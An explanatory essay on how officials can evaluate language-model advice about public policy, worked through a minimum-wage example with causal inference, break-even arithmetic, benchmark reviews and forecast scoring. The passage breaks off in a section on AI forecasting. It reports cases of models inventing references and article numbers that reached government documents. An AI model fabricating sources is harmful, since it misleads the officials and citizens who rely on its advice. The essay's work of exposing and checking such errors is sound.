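# Judging AI Advice on Public Policy When the Decision Cannot Be Rerun

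## Why the results of a policy are hard to learn from

Ministers, legislators and civil servants now ask large language models about public policy. Developers train these programs, which include ChatGPT, to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. In March 2025 it emerged that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to take up AI and received a ten-point list of barriers, as Villegas reported in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (2025). In November 2026 the secretary-general of the European Parliament, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI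 cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*. Kazakhstan's parliament has used its own platform, AI-Quryltai, to draft a first bill, on children's safety online. The plans described in Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform* include software to model a proposed law's effects on citizens and the economy.

How common this is depends on what one counts. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments*, 88% of parliaments report using AI. That figure is preliminary, and the survey behind it eventually covered 118 chambers in 89 countries, as Rey (2026) notes in *Governance, Data, Technology*. But Tech.eu reported in 2026 that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025.

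Most documented uses of AI in policy work involve text. British officials used an in-house tool, Consult, to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector by theme. The sorting took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result, according to government figures reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a flaw in draft legislation that was letting online casinos escape about €2 million in tax a month. Anyone with the time can check work like this against the responses or the statute, though checking took the European Parliament's lawyers two days.

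Advice on whether to adopt a policy is harder to check. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had a language model draft a strategy against violent crime and revise it in rounds as simulated stakeholders criticised each version. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes the final document as more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a single request, but still fit only to start a discussion. No city adopted the strategy as part of the exercise, so RAND's work produced no evidence on whether it would have reduced violent crime.

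Suppose a government is considering a 10% rise in its national minimum wage, and an official asks a model whether to go ahead. The model's answer is yes, with a prediction that pay for the lowest earners will rise and few jobs will be lost. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing, so the advice rests on an older labour market unless the official supplies newer figures or the model can search for them. Newer figures can fix that weakness, but nobody can observe, before or after the decision, the same country in the same years without the rise.

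### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians write this down as potential outcomes, in a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended in the 1970s. Pick one outcome, say the percentage of people under 25 who are in work two years after the decision. Y(1) is the value it takes if the country raises the minimum wage, and Y(0) is the value it takes if the country leaves the wage alone. Both refer to the same country on the same date. The treatment effect, which is the difference the rise makes, is

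Y(1) − Y(0).

If the government goes ahead, its statistical office will eventually publish Y(1). Y(0) is then the counterfactual, what would have happened under the option that was not chosen, and it can never be observed. If the government declines, the office will publish Y(0), and Y(1) will be missing. Either way, somebody has to estimate one of the two numbers needed to calculate the effect. Last year's employment rate can't replace the missing number, because employment would have changed over two years anyway.

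Nobel laureates in economics disagreed about the American stimulus bill of 2009. James Buchanan, Edward Prescott, Vernon Smith and Gary Becker held that some $800 billion of government borrowing and spending would fail to improve the economy, while Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz thought it would help and should be larger. In a City Journal essay, an invented economist predicts that unemployment in two years will be 8% with the bill and 10% without it, an effect of −2 points. The bill passes, and two years later unemployment is 10%. He replies that conditions got worse than anyone expected, that unemployment would have been 12% without the bill, and that the effect was −2 points, as he predicted. In the notation above, his prediction of Y(1) was two points too low, and he then raised his estimate of Y(0) by two points. He may be right, but the unemployment figures can't show that he is wrong.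 Anyone defending a model's advice after the fact can make the same argument.

### What comparisons can recover

A randomised trial gets round the missing outcome by giving up on the single case. Imagine that the government could set the minimum wage town by town, and that it drew lots among 200 towns to pick 100 for the rise. Each town still shows only one of its two outcomes. But the 100 towns without the rise now supply an average Y(0), and because only chance separated them from the rest, that average can stand in for what the other 100 would have shown. In any comparison of two groups,

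observed gap = average effect on the treated group + the gap that would have existed anyway,

and drawing lots makes the last term zero, apart from luck. City Journal's essay traces the device to the American polymath C. S. Peirce in 1884. Its great merit is that chance also spreads out the causes of which the experimenter knows nothing.

Chance affects the comparison less as the number of towns grows. If youth employment varies between towns with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely an outcome varies) of 5 percentage points, the gap between two groups of 100 towns will typically differ from the true effect by about 0.7 points, which is 5 × √(2/100). With one town in each group, the typical error is about 7 points, which is larger than any plausible effect of a 10% rise. A nation that makes one decision for its whole territory is in a worse position, because it has no second group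 to compare with, even if it makes the decision at random.

When a policy was not assigned by lottery, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is a real event that separated similar groups almost at random. Regional borders provide many. Suppose one region raises its minimum wage by 10% and its neighbour does not, and the share of under-25s in work changes as follows (the figures are invented).

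| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the rise | 60.0% | 59.0% | −1.0 |
| Neighbouring region | 64.0% | 63.4% | −0.6 |

Youth employment fell by 1.0 point in the region with the rise and by 0.6 points in the region next door. Instead of reporting the full point as the loss, the analyst subtracts the second change from the first, which gives −1.0 − (−0.6) = −0.4 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It also removes the lasting gap between the two regions, which was 4 points at the start.

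The estimate assumes that both regions would have moved in parallel without the rise, which is again a claim about an unobserved Y(0). If a large employer was about to close in the first region, and youth employment there would have fallen by 1.2 points anyway, the true effect of the rise was a gain of 0.2 points. Researchers check whether the regions moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this can't prove that they would have continued to do so. Workers and customers can also cross the border, in which case the policy has affected the neighbouring region too.

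The best-known example is the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum wage in April 1992 while Pennsylvania did not. In a 1994 paper, David Card and Alan Krueger found no loss of jobs in New Jersey's fast-food restaurants relative to Pennsylvania's. David Neumark and William Wascher later repeated the comparison with payroll records and found a loss. Competent researchers disagreed even with a clear comparison between neighboring states, a single industry and a published method.

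When the minimum wage rises nationally, no region is left unaffected to serve as a comparison. Researchers can instead compare regions where many workers earn the minimum with regions where few do, since the rise should have a larger effect in the former. In 2012, Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues similarly compared American states that received more federal money from the 2009 stimulus with states that received less, and found that the extra money created jobs. The invented economist's critics are therefore not quite as helpless as they appear in the story. But such a comparison can't measure effects that were the same in every state, including any effect of the programme on interest rates or expected taxes, and much of the laureates' disagreement was about those effects.

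Synthetic control goes further by building a comparison country out of several others. The analyst assigns non-negative weights, adding up to 1, to countries that did not adopt the policy, so that their weighted average tracks the adopting country as closely as possible in the years before the change. For a minimum wage, the mixture might be 50% of one country, 30% of another and 20% of a third. After the change, the weighted average serves as the estimate of Y(0), and the difference between it and the real country's outcome is the estimated effect. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller applied this method in 2015 to German reunification, a one-time event. Their synthetic West Germany was mostly Austria and the United States, with smaller shares of Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. By 2003 its output per head was about 12% higher than that of the real West Germany.

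To judge how much such a gap means, the analyst runs the same procedure on countries where no such change happened. If gaps of 12% turn up there as well, the German one is weak evidence. The method can also give a wrong estimate, with no sign of the error, when another shock hits only the adopting country after the change, because the mixture doesn't include that shock. Because the method needs years of data from after the decision, it can help to grade old advice but can't help a minister who has to act on new advice this month.

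### Delay, coincidence, adaptation and disputed goals

Even where a decent comparison exists, a policy's effects can take a long time to appear. A higher minimum wage raises pay within weeks, but its effect on jobs may take years, because firms that replace staff with machines tend to do so when the old equipment wears out. A one-year study and a ten-year study can therefore both be sound and still reach different results. With AI advice, the government may also have switched to another model by the time the results are in, and the old model's record may reveal little about the new one. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, includes sudden model changes among the dangers she describes to Stokel-Walker.

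Governments also rarely change one thing at a time. A minimum wage rise may come in the same budget as a payroll tax cut, and in the same year as a jump in energy prices. The problem is worse in foreign policy. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Laboratories to Language Models* gives the example of American controls on the export of semiconductor technology to China. If Chinese manufacturers catch up within five years, it will be hard to tell how far the controls hastened this by pushing China to build its own industry. The effects of the controls are mixed with those of Chinese subsidies and Western research, and there is no otherwise identical China without the controls to compare against.

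People adapt to a policy, often before it takes effect. Employers who expect a higher minimum wage can hold back on hiring, trim hours or raise prices, and their memory of the last increase may change how they respond to the next. In 1976, Robert Lucas raised this as a general objection to economic forecasting models. A relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because the behaviour behind it changes too. The same objection applies to a language model that has learned from accounts of past wage rises. People can also adapt to how governments get advice. Chris Schmitz, a researcher who studies AI in government, points out that the UK already has an AI tool for objecting to planning applications. If officials rely on software to summarise a public consultation, anyone who wants a particular summary has a reason to flood the consultation with generated responses.

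Lastly, people may agree on every number and still disagree about whether the policy worked. If the rise gives a million workers another £20 a week and causes 10,000 others to lose their jobs, people can't use statistics to settle whether that is a good result. A later section discusses what an adviser can do about this.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber distinguished "tame" problems, such as a position in chess, from the "wicked" problems of social policy. A chess player can tell when the problem is solved and can try again without penalty. Planners have no agreed statement of the problem, and the consequences of a solution keep unfolding, so the test never ends. Rittel and Webber called every attempt a one-shot operation. Trial and error is of limited help when each trial changes the situation for the next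 one. If a city builds a motorway to see how it works and it works badly, the city cannot simply undo it, because people have moved house, firms have relocated around it and the money has been spent.

### Policies that governments can try in part

Governments can test many parts of policy on some people or places, and have done so for decades. Rittel and Webber therefore went too far when they concluded that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail. From the late 1960s to the early 1980s, American researchers ran large randomised trials of a negative income tax, housing allowances and health insurance. The welfare debate of the 1990s led to more than 30 others, by City Journal's count. A government can also introduce a measure region by region and use the late regions as a comparison for the early ones.

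The results of a partial trial may not hold elsewhere. In 1981 and 1982 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman had police in Minneapolis respond to minor domestic-violence calls in one of three ways, chosen at random: arrest the assailant, advise both parties, or send the assailant away for eight hours. Arrest led to fewer repeat calls, and many American jurisdictions made it mandatory. Researchers then repeated the trial in six places. Arrest again reduced reoffending in three of them, but in the other three the arrested men reoffended more. Sherman proposed that arrest shames people in stable communities with high employment and angers them elsewhere. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, so it would need further trials to test it.

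According to the same essay, about a fifth of 122 randomised criminology trials, run between 1957 and 2004 with at least 100 subjects each, found a statistically significant fall in crime. Independent groups formally repeated four of the successful programmes and got consistent benefits from none. Some of the other four-fifths may still have worked, because a trial with a hundred or two hundred subjects will often miss a modest effect. Even so, the results suggest that most of the evidence goes against an adviser, human or machine, who is confident that a new crime programme will work.

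A partial trial can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. If 100 towns raise their minimum wage, their shops still compete with shops in towns that did not, so they struggle to raise prices to cover the cost. If the whole country raises its minimum wage, every competitor faces the same increase, and shops can all raise their prices. The town trial could therefore overstate the job losses from the national policy.

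Other decisions can hardly be applied to only part of a population. A country cannot go to war in a random half of its provinces, or give some citizens a new constitution and the rest the old one. Joining a currency union or abandoning a fixed exchange rate is mostly the same. A minimum wage is easier to apply selectively than these, but harder than a job-training scheme. A government can vary it by region or age if the politics allow, but usually doesn't.

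### The record of human experts

A fair test compares a model with the advisers a government would otherwise use. A minister who distrusts the model's advice will presumably ask a person, who cannot observe Y(0), the outcome without the policy, either. Human experts also disagree, as six laureates did when they split four to two over the stimulus.

Governments have trouble judging those advisers too. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that an experiment both tests a claim and gives outsiders something to audit, since checking whether a researcher followed a stated procedure takes far less work than redoing the research. Foreign policy analysts have no equivalent. The American intelligence community's standards, set out in Directive 203, require analysis to draw on all relevant information and consider plausible alternatives, but it is very hard to show that an analyst failed to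 do so.

The best evidence on how well experts forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over roughly two decades, he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question asked the expert to put a probability on each of three possible futures, such as a country's growth rate staying in its recent range, rising above it or falling below it. Tetlock scored the estimates once the outcomes were known.

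On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three futures equal odds, and they did worse than simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Tetlock's "hedgehogs", who explained most things by one big idea, did worse than his "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them somewhat. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality. Experts whom the media sought out tended to be more overconfident than the rest. Accuracy also fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and the experts showed little skill on questions several years out, where much of policy lies.

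Tetlock also recorded how the experts explained their wrong predictions. Many argued that the predicted event had almost happened, would happen soon, or would have happened but for an unforeseeable shock. They changed their minds less than they had earlier agreed they should if their predictions failed. City Journal's economist with his revised 12% is an invented example of this real habit.

These results set a low standard for a model to beat, but they cover only part of what a policy adviser needs to know. Tetlock mainly asked experts what would happen, because he could score those answers. Someone who advises on raising the minimum wage needs to know where youth employment is already heading and how much the raise would change it. The experts did poorly on the first kind of question, which is the easier one.

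## Splitting a recommendation into claims and choosing a test for each

The official who asked whether to raise the minimum wage got a yes. Nobody can test that answer as a whole, because it rests on several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The official's first job is to list the claims separately. Almost any recommendation contains four kinds of claims.

| Kind of claim | Example from the minimum-wage advice | Test that suits it |
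|---|---|---|
| Factual claim | A million workers earn less than the proposed minimum. | Trace the figure to its source and recompute it. |
| Predicted effect | The rise will cost 10,000 jobs. | Compare it with the results of trials and natural experiments, and check the adviser's record on similar predictions. |
| Value judgement | Higher pay for many is worth the loss of some jobs. | No test can show it to be true or false. State it openly, change it, and see whether the recommendation changes. |
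| Claim about feasibility | Inspectors can enforce the new rate from April. | Ask the people who would do the work, check their staff, budget and legal powers, and look at how the last rise went. |

A test that works for one kind of claim can be useless for another. A wage survey can show how many people earn less than the proposed minimum, but not how many jobs the increase would eliminate, since that depends on an outcome nobody observes.

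Real advice usually mixes the four kinds of claim. "Few jobs will be lost" combines a prediction of how many with a judgement that the number is small. "Small firms can afford it" combines three kinds. The firms' current profits are a matter of fact, the number that would close is a prediction, and how many closures a country should accept is a value judgement. The official can ask the model to list the claims in its advice, but should compare the list with the original text, because the list can easily leave out unstated assumptions.

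Advice often recommends one option without comparing it to the alternatives. "Raise the minimum wage by 10%" implies that this is better than doing nothing, a 5% rise, or a tax credit for low earners. The official should write those alternatives down too, because a smaller rise could be the better choice even if every figure in the advice is right.

In August 2026 Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, separated claims in much this way. The US Department of Health and Human Services had set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring programmes to teach abstinence only. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Cooper accepted that the government could form its own view of how to prevent teenage pregnancy, "or even whether it is worth preventing at all". But he blocked the conditions while the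 case continues. According to The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies*, he wrote that the department had given no explanation or evidence for demanding abstinence alone everywhere. Cooper left the choice of aim, a value judgement, to the government, but he expected evidence on whether teaching only abstinence would serve that aim, which is a question about effects.

### How wrong the forecast can be before the advice changes

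Suppose the model gives the official the following figures, which are invented for this example. A million workers earn less than the new minimum. The rise will cause 10,000 of them to lose their jobs, with an 80% interval of 0 to 30,000, meaning the model gives an 80% chance that the true number is in that range. Workers who keep their jobs will gain an average of £1,200 a year. Those who lose their jobs will be an average of £15,000 a year worse off, which is less than a full year's pay because some will find other work.

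Call the number of lost jobs J. The workers who keep their jobs gain 1,200 × (1,000,000 − J) between them, and the others lose 15,000 × J. Subtracting the second from the first gives

net gain = 1,200,000,000 − 16,200 × J.

This is zero when J = 1,200,000,000 ÷ 16,200, or about 74,000 jobs, which is 7.4% of the million.

| Jobs lost | Gains of those who keep their jobs (£m a year) | Losses of those who don't (£m a year) | Net gain (£m a year) |
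|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 1,188 | 150 | 1,038 |
| 30,000 | 1,164 | 450 | 714 |
| 74,000 | 1,111 | 1,110 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 1,080 | 1,500 | −420 |

The official doesn't need to know whether the rise would eliminate 10,000 jobs or 25,000, because the advice changes only if the loss could exceed the break-even of 74,000. That is more than seven times the forecast and about two and a half times the top of the interval, so a model could be a rather poor forecaster and still be right to recommend this rise. A later section covers how accurately models predict effects of this kind.

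The other figures can also be wrong. The break-even share of affected workers is the average gain divided by the sum of the average gain and the average loss, which is 1,200 ÷ 16,200, or about 7%. If the average gain is £600 and the average loss £30,000, the share falls to 600 ÷ 30,600, or about 2%. That is 19,600 jobs, well inside the model's interval. In this example, a single error would have to be very large to reverse the advice, but several moderate errors in the same direction could also reverse it.

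The calculation also leaves out employers and consumers. The £1,188 million that workers gain comes mostly from lower profits and higher prices. If the official counts those costs pound for pound, they cancel the workers' gains, leaving the £150 million lost by people who are out of work. The answer is then no, however few jobs disappear, unless the rise brings some other benefit, such as lower staff turnover. There are reasons to give employers and customers less weight, since many of them are better off than the workers, but these are value judgements. So is the assumption that £1 lost by someone who is out of a job matters no more than £1 gained by someone in work, which a later section takes up. The advice would still hold if job losses were seven times the forecast, but it may not hold if the official weighs the gains and losses of these groups differently.

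### Checking the facts

Factual claims are the easiest to test, so there is little excuse for skipping them. For the figure of a million workers, the official opens the source that the model named and looks for the number. If it is there, the official checks what it covers. A count that includes apprentices, or one from two years ago, may be accurate and still be wrong for this purpose. Then someone who has not seen the model's answer recomputes the figure from the latest wage data. The result matters for the decision because the break-even falls to 37,000 lost jobs if only 500,000 workers earn less than the new minimum.

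The Open Data Institute, a research body in London, has tested how well models answer factual questions about British public services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* says the test drew on more than 22,000 prompts, but that is the size of the whole collection. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* that they ran seven of the eleven models on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

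A language model wrote the questions, in the style of online forum posts, along with expected answers taken from the text of gov.uk, the British government's website. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs. Another model then split each tested answer into single claims and compared them with the expected answer. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is high when the expected answer supports most of the claims and there are at least as many supported claims as facts in the expected answer.

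The eleven models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87 when they had no sample answers to imitate. Their median scores were higher, between 0.86 and 0.96, so a typical answer was good, but a minority were bad enough to pull the average down. Every model declined to answer less than 2% of the time, so a user would get little warning that an answer was bad. The errors that the Open Data Institute published include an answer from Llama 3.1 8B that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, and one from Qwen3-32B that a pregnant woman could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where the grant is not available.

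The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the top score, 0.87, although on average it made about 17 more claims than there were facts in the expected answer. For Claude to score that high, the small model checking its claims must have accepted at least three-quarters of them in a typical answer. The expected answers were only about 500 characters long, so that is more claims than they contained facts. Either Claude repeated itself or the checker accepted claims that the expected answer didn't support, and both would raise the score. However, all the tested models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

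The form of the question also matters. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) describes a test of 24 models on more than 8,000 questions about British public health guidance. The best models got over 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, but did worse when they had to write their own. An official who asks for advice gets free text, so the free-text scores are the relevant ones.

Some governments restrict the model to documents they trust. The British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its developers raised the share of accurate answers from 76% to 90%, and that many of the answers that failed were incomplete. The developers credit their own data scientists and better underlying models, so the improvement doesn't show how much the restriction helped. The restriction does make claims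 easier to trace, because their sources are all on GOV.UK.

Most ministries can't produce an accuracy figure like 90% for their own subject. Jeni Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government on responsible AI, points out in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that public bodies often lack collections of questions with good, correct answers. A labour ministry could make one with fairly little effort by having its statisticians write 100 questions about wages and employment whose answers they know. If a model gets 90 of them right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between about 84% and 96%, which is precise enough for the ministry to decide how much checking the model's answers need.

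### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent sources, and some of these have reached official documents. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew its draft national policy on AI after the news site News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. According to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, the journals were real, but their editors confirmed that the articles were fake. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated references without checking them. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the consultancy's health report for a Canadian province cited fake studies under the names of real researchers. Checkers therefore need to find the article itself, because a fake reference can name a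 real journal or a real researcher.

Spot checks can easily miss fake references. An official who checked ten of South Africa's 67 references at random would have had about a 36% chance of missing all six fakes. A better approach is to start with the references that the recommendation depends on and check every one.

Sometimes a figure depends entirely on an invented source. A White House report on children's health, published in May 2025, estimated that 25–40% of mild asthma cases were overprescribed, citing an article that did not exist. Harold Farber, the supposed first author, called the claim an overgeneralisation of his research. PolitiFact found that the updated report dropped the figures but kept a vaguer claim that there is evidence of overprescription. The Washington Post had found a marker often associated with ChatGPT in some of the report's links, according to *South Africa Joins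 Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. If the source for the £15,000 loss in the minimum wage example turned out to be fake, the official would need to find another estimate and recalculate the break-even, not just delete the footnote.

A real article may also fail to support the claim, so someone has to open the study and read it. In the American case about teenage pregnancy, Cooper wrote that some of the health studies cited by the department appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims they were cited for. He called this a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but that is not a finding that anyone at the department had used AI.

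A model's references can all pass the check and still mislead by what they omit. A model could support its forecast of few job losses with Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey and leave out Neumark and Wascher's, which used payroll data and found the opposite. The official should also search for the strongest opposing study, or ask a second model to find it, and then trace that one as well.

### Whether the advice resembles expert work

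Checking facts one by one is slow and doesn't test the recommendation itself. Several research groups have instead tested whether a model's advice looks like something an expert would have written. This is convenient because many expert documents already exist and nobody has to wait years for a result. The results are useful, but mostly for purposes other than judging whether a policy is a good idea.

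*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyBench, a test built from 721 Chinese and 603 American policy documents. Its 20,935 questions test whether a model can recall what a policy contains, understand its aims and the groups it affects, or apply it to a situation. Of eleven models, DeepSeek-R1 did best with 66%, and the weakest scored 58%. Four outside experts answered a sample of 120 questions and got 82% right on recall, 88% on understanding and 90% on application. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because the experts had the policy texts in front of them. The models seem to have worked from memory, since the paper attributes their recall mistakes to failures to retrieve facts from their training.

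More than a third of the questions are about dates, article numbers and similar details, and only 256, about 1%, require a decision in a scenario. Even these have an answer in the policy text. One is about what a new pipeline safety rule would have required during a leak, and the correct answer is to place response staff in predefined zones. Answering it doesn't require knowing whether the rule prevents leaks or is worth its cost. A model with a perfect score could state exactly who a minimum-wage law covers and what an employer must do to comply. That would help with factual claims and some feasibility claims, but it wouldn't show that the model can predict how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose.

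Matching an answer key can also be a narrow skill. In one sample question, the cost of a $2 million disaster-relief project rises by 1.91%, and the federal government pays 80%. The answer key lists the local government's payment as $7,640, which is its share of the increase alone. Its share of the whole cost is $407,640, and the question as printed doesn't make clear which amount is meant.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested a task closer to an adviser's work. Six models were given a description of the legal changes in each of 15 Romanian bills and had to write the most likely official memorandum explaining the reasons for the bill. Each model did this five times per bill, which produced 450 texts. A language model then scored each text from 1 to 5 on how close it came to the real memorandum. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5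 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models scored between 3.75 and 4.0.

These scores are hard to interpret. The judge never gave less than 3, so a 4 is less impressive than it sounds. It also tended to score longer texts higher (correlation 0.56), and the three best models wrote about twice as much as the others or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 often found the right types of argument but filled them in with invented article numbers and wrong dates. A busy reader could easily assume from the competent structure that the details were right too. All the models did better on bills that put EU directives into national law, which follow a standard pattern, than on unusual bills, such as one earmarking money for a particular religious institution.

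A larger problem is that an explanatory memorandum is the case a bill's sponsors make for it, so a model gets full marks for reproducing the arguments for a bad bill and loses marks for pointing out the flaw. A good model would write a convincing memorandum for a labour ministry in favour of the 10% rise, and could presumably do the same for an employers' federation that opposed it. The official could not tell from the quality of the two documents which side was right.

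*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cardiff University, drew on 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. It took about 490 recommendations from these reports and paired each with the evidence behind it. The study gave language models the evidence and asked them for a recommendation, and subject experts then rated 240 of those written by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 3, these scored about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the human recommendation. The experts judged around 60% of them actionable, meaning an agency could put them into practice.

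That 60% is hard to use without a comparison, because the researchers don't report how many of the human recommendations the experts would have called actionable. The gap between 2.8 and 2.5 could mean that the model offers a different perspective on the problem, as Edwards and colleagues suggest, or that it missed what the human authors thought most important. The researchers leave feasibility within particular institutions for future work. No agency tried the recommendations, so nobody knows whether following them would have made any child safer.

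Low scores on tests like these are still a good reason to reject a model. A model that can't describe what a law contains, or produce the arguments a competent civil servant would raise, is unlikely to give good advice about changing that law. High scores are much weaker evidence for accepting a model. At best they show that it performs about as well as the experts it resembles, which is a modest achievement because Tetlock found that experts forecast poorly.

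### Good decisions and good outcomes

How a policy turns out is an unreliable test of the advice behind it, even if likeness to experts is also a poor yardstick. The policy's effect is hard to measure. Even if someone could measure it perfectly, a good decision can have a bad result, and people are bad at judging a decision separately from its result.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, showed that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. In one case, a doctor decides to go ahead with an operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Students who read that the man survived rated the doctor's thinking more highly than did those who read that he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. When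 asked, students agreed that the outcome should make no difference to their rating. In other cases, about gambling for money, students also thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. After a national decision, the result of the rejected option is unknown, so critics and supporters can each imagine whatever result suits them.

The same thing can happen with the minimum wage. Suppose that, on the best evidence available, the rise has a 95% chance of eliminating 10,000 jobs and a 5% chance of eliminating 100,000. The first case produces a net gain of £1,038 million and the second a net loss of £420 million, for a probability-weighted average gain of about £965 million. If the official accepts the values behind the calculation, adopting the rise is clearly the right decision. But if 100,000 jobs are lost, an inquiry will probably conclude that the advice was bad. The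 opposite error attracts less attention, because nobody would hold an inquiry if a model invented its sources, ignored half the research and recommended a rise that happened to go well.

Outcomes carry some information about the quality of advice. Suppose half of all advisers are careful and half are careless, and that policies go badly wrong 5% of the time when a careful adviser recommends them and 20% of the time when a careless one does. After one disaster, the chance that the adviser was careless rises from 50% to 80%. After one policy without a disaster, it falls only to about 46%. A bad result is therefore a good reason to re-examine the advice, but one success gives hardly any reason to trust the next recommendation.

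When the government decides, the official should file the list of claims with a source for each, the interval for job losses, the break-even, the value judgements, the options the government rejected, the date and the model version. A later reviewer can then check whether the figure of a million workers was correct at the time, and whether that year's evidence supported the model's estimate of how unlikely 100,000 lost jobs were.

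## Scoring forecasts, including forecasts about policies not adopted

One successful policy is little reason to trust the adviser who recommended it. Several hundred good predictions are a better reason, and they can be about different kinds of events. An election, a central bank's interest-rate decision and the release of next quarter's unemployment figure are each one-time events, but a forecaster who assigns probabilities to these and hundreds of others builds a record that can be scored. Tetlock scored experts this way, and researchers now do the same with language models.

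### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes its original purpose as checking forecasters and rewarding the accurate ones. If p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)².

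A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the official asks a model whether unemployment will be above 6% in a year, and the model answers 70%. If unemployment is above 6%, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it isn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25.

A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports it can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other answer has a worse expected score. Reporting 90% or 50%, for example, would worsen it to 0.25. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, which *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines as one where nobody can expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs.

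The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution, as *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) explains. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 80% to 50 of the events and 20% to the other 50, and 40 of the first group and 10 of the second happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores a better 0.16, and is more useful to someone planning a budget.

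A forecaster's record is weak evidence until it covers many questions. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, anywhere from four to nine of them may well happen. With a hundred such forecasts, the number will usually fall between 61 and 79. Few ministries ask a hundred scorable questions a year, so most of the evidence comes from public forecasting contests.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

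The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, the answers can't be in any model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them by filling templates with regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where people bet on events or submit probabilities.

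*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported the first results, in which the best models did about as well as members of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters. As late as October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) cited the statistician Nate Silver's prediction that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two years.

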